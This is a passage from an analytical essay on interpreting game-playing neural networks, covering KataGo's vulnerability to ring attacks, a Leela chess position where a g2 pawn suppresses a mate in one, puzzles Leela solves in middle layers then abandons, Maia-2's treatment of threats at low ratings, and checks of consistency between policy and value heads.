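| Games in which the ring attack succeeded | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Ladders whose outcome a probe read correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |

For the first row, Ju and colleagues added an output head that predicts the final owner of each point, from −1 for White to 1 for Black. They tested it on 24 of the games in which the attack had succeeded against KataGo. The correct answer is always −1 or 1, so a network that answered 0 for every stone would have an error of 1. ResTNet's average error is no better than that.

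That average may combine good and bad judgements, though. A completely wrong answer has a squared error of 4. If each network judged every ring either perfectly or completely wrongly, the errors in the table would mean that the convolutional network got about 64% of rings wrong and ResTNet about 27%. These figures are close to the shares of games in which the attack succeeded, so the networks may mostly be losing the rings they misjudge.

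The second row comes from 720 games, 30 from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The stated margins of error, about three percentage points, are calculated as if the games were independent. Games from the same opening probably resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is larger, but a drop from 70% to 24% is hard to explain by chance. ResTNet was also the stronger player, winning 60.9% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network, but that difference seems too small to explain the drop.

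The ladder result is weaker evidence because it concerns only recognition. Ju and colleagues froze each network and trained a probe, a new output head, to predict whether the player being chased would escape. Neither network uses this probe to choose moves. They also counted any output between −0.5 and 0.5 as wrong, so a probe with many outputs near zero could score less than 50%, even though half of the ladders ended in escape. To test whether ResTNet uses this information, an experimenter could add a ladder breaker, as in the Leela Zero experiment, and check whether the policy head's logit for the chasing move falls.

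KataGo would allow an unusually direct version of this test. Its input includes a hand-made grid marking the stones a ladder can capture, so a successful ladder probe would reveal little about what the network had learned. But an experimenter could change this grid without moving any stones. The network would be relying on the supplied answer if its policy output followed the grid, and working out the ladder for itself if the output followed the stones.

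The comparison between architectures shows that ResTNet loses fewer rings, but it doesn't replace minimal pairs, because ResTNet's evaluation might still swing when a stone or two breaks the ring.

### The g2 pawn and a mate in one

Lin and colleagues report a chess position in which White can give checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen. Leela's policy head gave this move a probability of 28.8%. Deleting White's pawn on g2 raised the probability to 91.7%, although the mate is available on both boards.

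| Move | Original board | Without the g2 pawn |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% (logit 2.04) | 91.7% (logit 3.59) |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% (logit 2.26) | 0.26% (logit −2.29) |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% (logit 1.95) | 0.61% (logit −1.42) |
| All other moves | 9.3% | 7.4% |

Lin and colleagues think the network overvalues White's defences. In their account, the g2 pawn makes White's position look secure, so the network rates a cautious move above an immediate win.

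But the other two moves may really have become worse. The g2 pawn defends White's queen on h3 and shields the king. With that pawn gone, taking on g7 leaves the queen undefended on h3. The policy head should then give that move a lower probability, and some of the difference would go to the mate only because the alternative was worse.

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so it is fair to compare each move with the remaining moves in the last row. Relative to them, the mate became about four times as likely, the pawn capture about 110 times less likely, and the capture on d7 about 34 times less likely. The mate would have risen to about 73% if only the two captures had become less likely relative to the remaining moves, and to about 62% if only the mate had become more likely. The fall of the two captures therefore accounts for a large part of the mate's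 rise, but not all of it.

The experiments inside the network don't settle which explanation is right. Removing an early feature that registers White's pawn on g2 raised the mate to 90.6%, even though the pawn was still on the board. This confirms that the information passes through that feature, but the later layers may have evaluated the rival moves as if the pawn were gone.

Lin and colleagues also tested two possible intermediate steps. After they removed the pawn, the activation of a feature for threats by an enemy rook or queen moved from g2 to g7. Copying that activation to g7 on the original board lowered the probability of the pawn capture from 35.78% to 32.58%. This is a fall of 0.14 in log-odds, compared with 5.4 from removing the pawn, so this feature alone explains very little of the change. Suppressing a feature for queen exchanges raised the probability of the mate by 3.62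 percentage points and that of the capture on d7 by 2.03. But removing the pawn reduced the probability of the capture on d7 to almost zero, so something else must have lowered it.

Lin and colleagues report no engine evaluations of the two rival moves on the edited board. If an engine found both moves much worse than before, the changes in their probabilities would be justified. Another useful edit would remove the g2 pawn and add a white piece that defends h3. If the mate's probability still rose above 90%, the loss of the queen's defender couldn't explain the rise.

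Neither explanation justifies the network's choice on the original board, where the policy head gave 71% of the probability to moves other than checkmate. No move can be better than checkmate, so the quality of the alternatives shouldn't matter, and the mate's probability should have been close to 100% on both boards.

It is also only one position, and an unusual one, because the network prefers another move to a mate in one. Without search, the same network solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles. A single position can't show how often an irrelevant pawn has this effect. To estimate that, researchers could delete one of the player's own pawns in many mate-in-one positions and check the leading alternative moves with an engine.

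### Four reasons why an output may not change

An unchanged output is harder to interpret than a changed one, because it can have at least four causes.

| Cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The concept doesn't matter in this position | Compare the engine's evaluations of both boards and of the candidate moves |
| The probability is saturated | Compare logits |
| A backup path compensates | Remove or patch the suspected backups as well |
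| The network recognises the structure but overrides it | Compare intermediate layers with the output |

The first cause isn't a failure, because a fork that wins a knight may make no difference to a player who is already giving checkmate. Similarly, Lovering and colleagues' Hex agent passed up a quick win because slower moves also won.

A probability is saturated when it is so close to 0 or 1 that a large change in the logit barely moves it. Suppose that a forking move's logit is 8 higher than that of the only serious alternative, and removing the fork reduces the difference to 5. The move's probability falls only from 99.97% to 99.33%, although its odds fall by a factor of 20.

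A network's backup representations can compensate for an edit to its activations, but removing a pin from the board changes the backups too. The output can then stay the same only if something else in the position still supports the same move, such as a pawn's attack on the knight that used to be pinned.

In the mate-in-one position, backups in the network may have compensated for an edit to its activations. The queen can capture on h7 safely because White's bishop on d3 protects it, and three features in different layers carry this information from d3 to h7. Blocking that route for all three lowered the mate's probability only from 28.75% to 23.35%. Setting the features' contributions to the opposite of their normal values lowered it to 0.7%. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the network spreads the information across layers. But the stronger edit does more than remove the bishop's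 contribution, and a reversed feature may disturb later layers in ways that no real position would.

The fourth cause is the most interesting for a test of concepts, because the network processes the structure and then favours another move anyway.

### Puzzles that Leela solves and then loses

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines puzzles in which the correct move is Leela's first choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The study reads each layer through the policy head, with the contributions of all later layers set to zero. In one puzzle, White can sacrifice the queen on c8 to force checkmate. That move had a probability of 72.8% after layer 5 and 61.5% after layer 12, but only 28.7% in the final output, which gave 63.7% to a capture on a7 that leaves White badly behind.

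The researchers selected difficult puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues did in their study of look-ahead, which gave them 8,648 lost puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. In 87.3% of the lost puzzles the correct line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the correct lines end in checkmate.

The correct move might have ranked first in a middle layer by luck, since there are 15 readings before the final one. In the study's example, the early layers also favour greedy captures, and the correct move is a capture in 77.9% of the lost puzzles.

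The researchers tested whether the middle-layer solutions depended on look-ahead. They took 2,068 puzzles in which patching indicated look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the last reading before the output. Cutting one attention weight that carries information about the future move knocked the correct move out of first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% for cutting the most heavily weighted other connection. A second weight in the next layer partly acts as a backup, and cutting both raised the figure to 44.4%. Look-ahead therefore contributes to many of the solutions that the network later abandons, though it may have found some of the others by luck.

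Leela's training did not favour this behaviour. Its policy head is trained to match the move counts of a search, and when the researchers ran that search on the lost puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the last reading before the output was closer to the search's move counts than the output was. The final layer usually helps in other positions, so the network seems to have learned a preference that suits ordinary games but not these puzzles.

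The study attributes the override to a preference for safety. Using Stockfish 8's evaluation terms, the researchers found that later layers put more weight on the player's own king safety and on reducing the opponent's threats. They then shifted the activations after layer 13 to make the policy give less weight to the opponent's threats. They chose the strength of this shift on other puzzles, and it recovered 71.7% of the lost puzzles.

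This is good evidence that the direction influences these decisions, but it doesn't show that the edit merely removed an override. On a general set of puzzles, the edited network also solved 34.4% of those that the original had not solved at any layer, where there was no earlier solution to recover. The edit probably also encourages forcing moves in general, which puzzles reward more often than ordinary games do.

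A test that recorded only the chosen move could miss all of this. If an experimenter broke the tactic in a lost puzzle, Leela would often play the same quiet move as before, so the tactic would appear to have no influence. But the output still gives the correct move some probability, which can change. For 86.3% of the lost puzzles, the researchers found a small edit to the board that lowered the correct move's log-odds by at least 1 while barely affecting a much weaker network. This shows that an overridden concept can still measurably affect the output. Because the researchers searched for edits with that effect, the figure doesn't show how strongly a typical edit would act.

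In the lost puzzles, the policy head misses the win, and the value head also underestimates the chance of winning from the puzzle board. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the value head does give a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the network's top move, but it makes those evaluations on boards where the move has already been played.

| Mean prediction for the player to move | Lost puzzles | Solved puzzles |
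|---|---|---|
| Win | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Draw | 42.1% | 21.6% |
| Loss | 36.3% | 15.4% |
| Win, after the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

If a draw counts as half a win, the average expected score is 0.43 in the lost puzzles and 0.74 in the solved ones. The two output heads therefore mostly agree on the lost puzzles, and both are wrong. The value head should predict the result of self-play games, in which the search chooses the moves. Since the search nearly always finds the correct move in these puzzles, the chance of winning should be well above 21.6%.

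### What Maia-2 ignores at a low rating

Leela's wrong answers to puzzles are mistakes by the standard of its own training. Maia-2, however, predicts human moves, and the best prediction for a low-rated player may be a blunder that leaves a threat unanswered.

Stockfish can show that a threat matters in the game, but not that a weak player would notice it. When Maia-2 is set to a low rating and doesn't respond to the threat, it may be doing exactly what its training rewards, so its output should be compared with human games. If removing the threat changes the moves of players rated below 1200, it should also change Maia-2's output at those ratings.

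Jiao and colleagues measured how often Maia-2's predicted moves ignored a relevant concept. A move counts as ignoring a threat to a piece if it neither moves nor defends that piece. At ratings too low for Maia-2 to choose the best move, its moves ignored the concept 93.7% of the time. The earlier comparison of probes and outputs showed that the concepts were nearly as readable at low ratings as at high ones. Maia-2 therefore still represents concepts that a program can label from the current board, even when its moves ignore them.

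Retraining only the policy head reduced the share of ignored concepts to 4.1% and the share of blunders from 52.5% to 8.0%. Jiao and colleagues trained another set of policy heads using only activations from the highest rating, to test whether the first set had simply learned to decode the activations produced at low ratings. The second set reached 80.0% accuracy at the lowest ratings, almost as high as the 82.8% of the policy heads trained on every rating. The activations must have a similar format at both ends of the scale, or a policy head trained at one end would fail at the other.

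The retrained policy heads may still have learned a shortcut. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate policy head for each concept, on positions in which that concept was relevant and weaker play went wrong. A head that always protects a threatened knight would do well in positions selected because the knight needs protecting. Each retrained head did worse on average than the original on positions for other concepts, in all but the lowest rating band. Jiao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that each head draws on knowledge of a specific concept, but a fixed response to one kind of threat would produce the same pattern.

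Minimal pairs could separate these explanations. In one position, saving the threatened knight is the best move. In the other, a small edit lets the player give checkmate, so the threat no longer matters. A policy head that uses the threat sensibly should switch to the mate, whereas one that always saves a threatened knight would still save it.

The amplified features that raised low-rated accuracy to 42.7% had a weaker effect of the same kind, reducing the share of ignored concepts to 48.6%. Since the edit barely changed how readable the concepts were, this fits the idea that Maia-2 represents a threat at low ratings but gives it less weight when choosing a move. The result doesn't show that the low-rated network computes the consequences of ignoring the threat, because all 172 concepts describe the current board. Jiao and colleagues leave multi-move plans to future work.

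### When the policy and value heads disagree

The policy head gives probabilities for each move and the value head estimates the game's outcome, so an edit can change one output while the other correctly stays the same. These invented examples show how.

| Effect of the edit | Probability of the tested move | Change in logit | Win probability | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoils one of two winning moves | 0.70 → 0.20 | −2.23 | 0.80 → 0.79 | −0.06 |
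| Weakens a position with only one sensible move | 0.98 → 0.97 | −0.42 | 0.60 → 0.30 | −1.25 |
| Spoils a winning move that the network was rejecting | 0.030 → 0.005 | −1.82 | 0.40 → 0.36 | −0.17 |

In the first row, the player can switch to the other winning move, so only the policy head needs to respond. In the second row, the best move is the same on both boards but leads to a worse result on one of them. An experimenter who recorded only one output head would miss one of these effects.

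The third row resembles Leela's lost puzzles. The policy head's probability for the move falls by only 2.5 percentage points, but the odds fall by a factor of six. In one of the real puzzles, cutting a single attention weight lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, a fall of 1.79 in log-odds. This is much smaller in percentage points than a fall from 70% to 50%, but more than twice as large in log-odds.

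There is also a way to check whether the two output heads fit together on a single board. The chance of winning a position should be the average of the chances after each move, weighted by how likely the player is to choose that move:

$$V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\,V(s \to m)$$

Here $\pi(m \mid s)$ is the policy head's probability for move $m$ on board $s$, and $V(s \to m)$ is the same player's chance of winning after that move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that the two sides nearly match on average. For the lost puzzles, the value head's direct estimate was 21.6% and the weighted average was 23.0%. The correct move had an average probability of 16.9%, but it contributed more than half of the weighted average because the value head rated the resulting positions highly.

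Averaging over thousands of puzzles hides how much the policy and value heads disagree on some boards. In the puzzle with the queen sacrifice on c8, the policy head gives the winning move a probability of 28.7%, and the value head gives a 100% chance of winning after it. The weighted average must therefore be at least 28.7%, but the value head's direct estimate is 12.3%. In another puzzle, the same calculation gives at least 35.7%, compared with a direct estimate of 8.3%.

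An experimenter can apply the same check to both boards of a minimal pair. If removing a fork lowers the weighted average but leaves the value head's direct estimate unchanged, the value head responds to the fork only after the forking move is played. If both fall, the value head already responds to the fork before that move.

Logits make the two output heads easier to compare, but a policy logit needs more context than a value logit. The log-odds of a move depend on the scores of the other moves as well as its own, as in the g2 pawn example. The experimenter should therefore also report the changes for the leading alternatives and the reference engine's evaluation of each on both boards.
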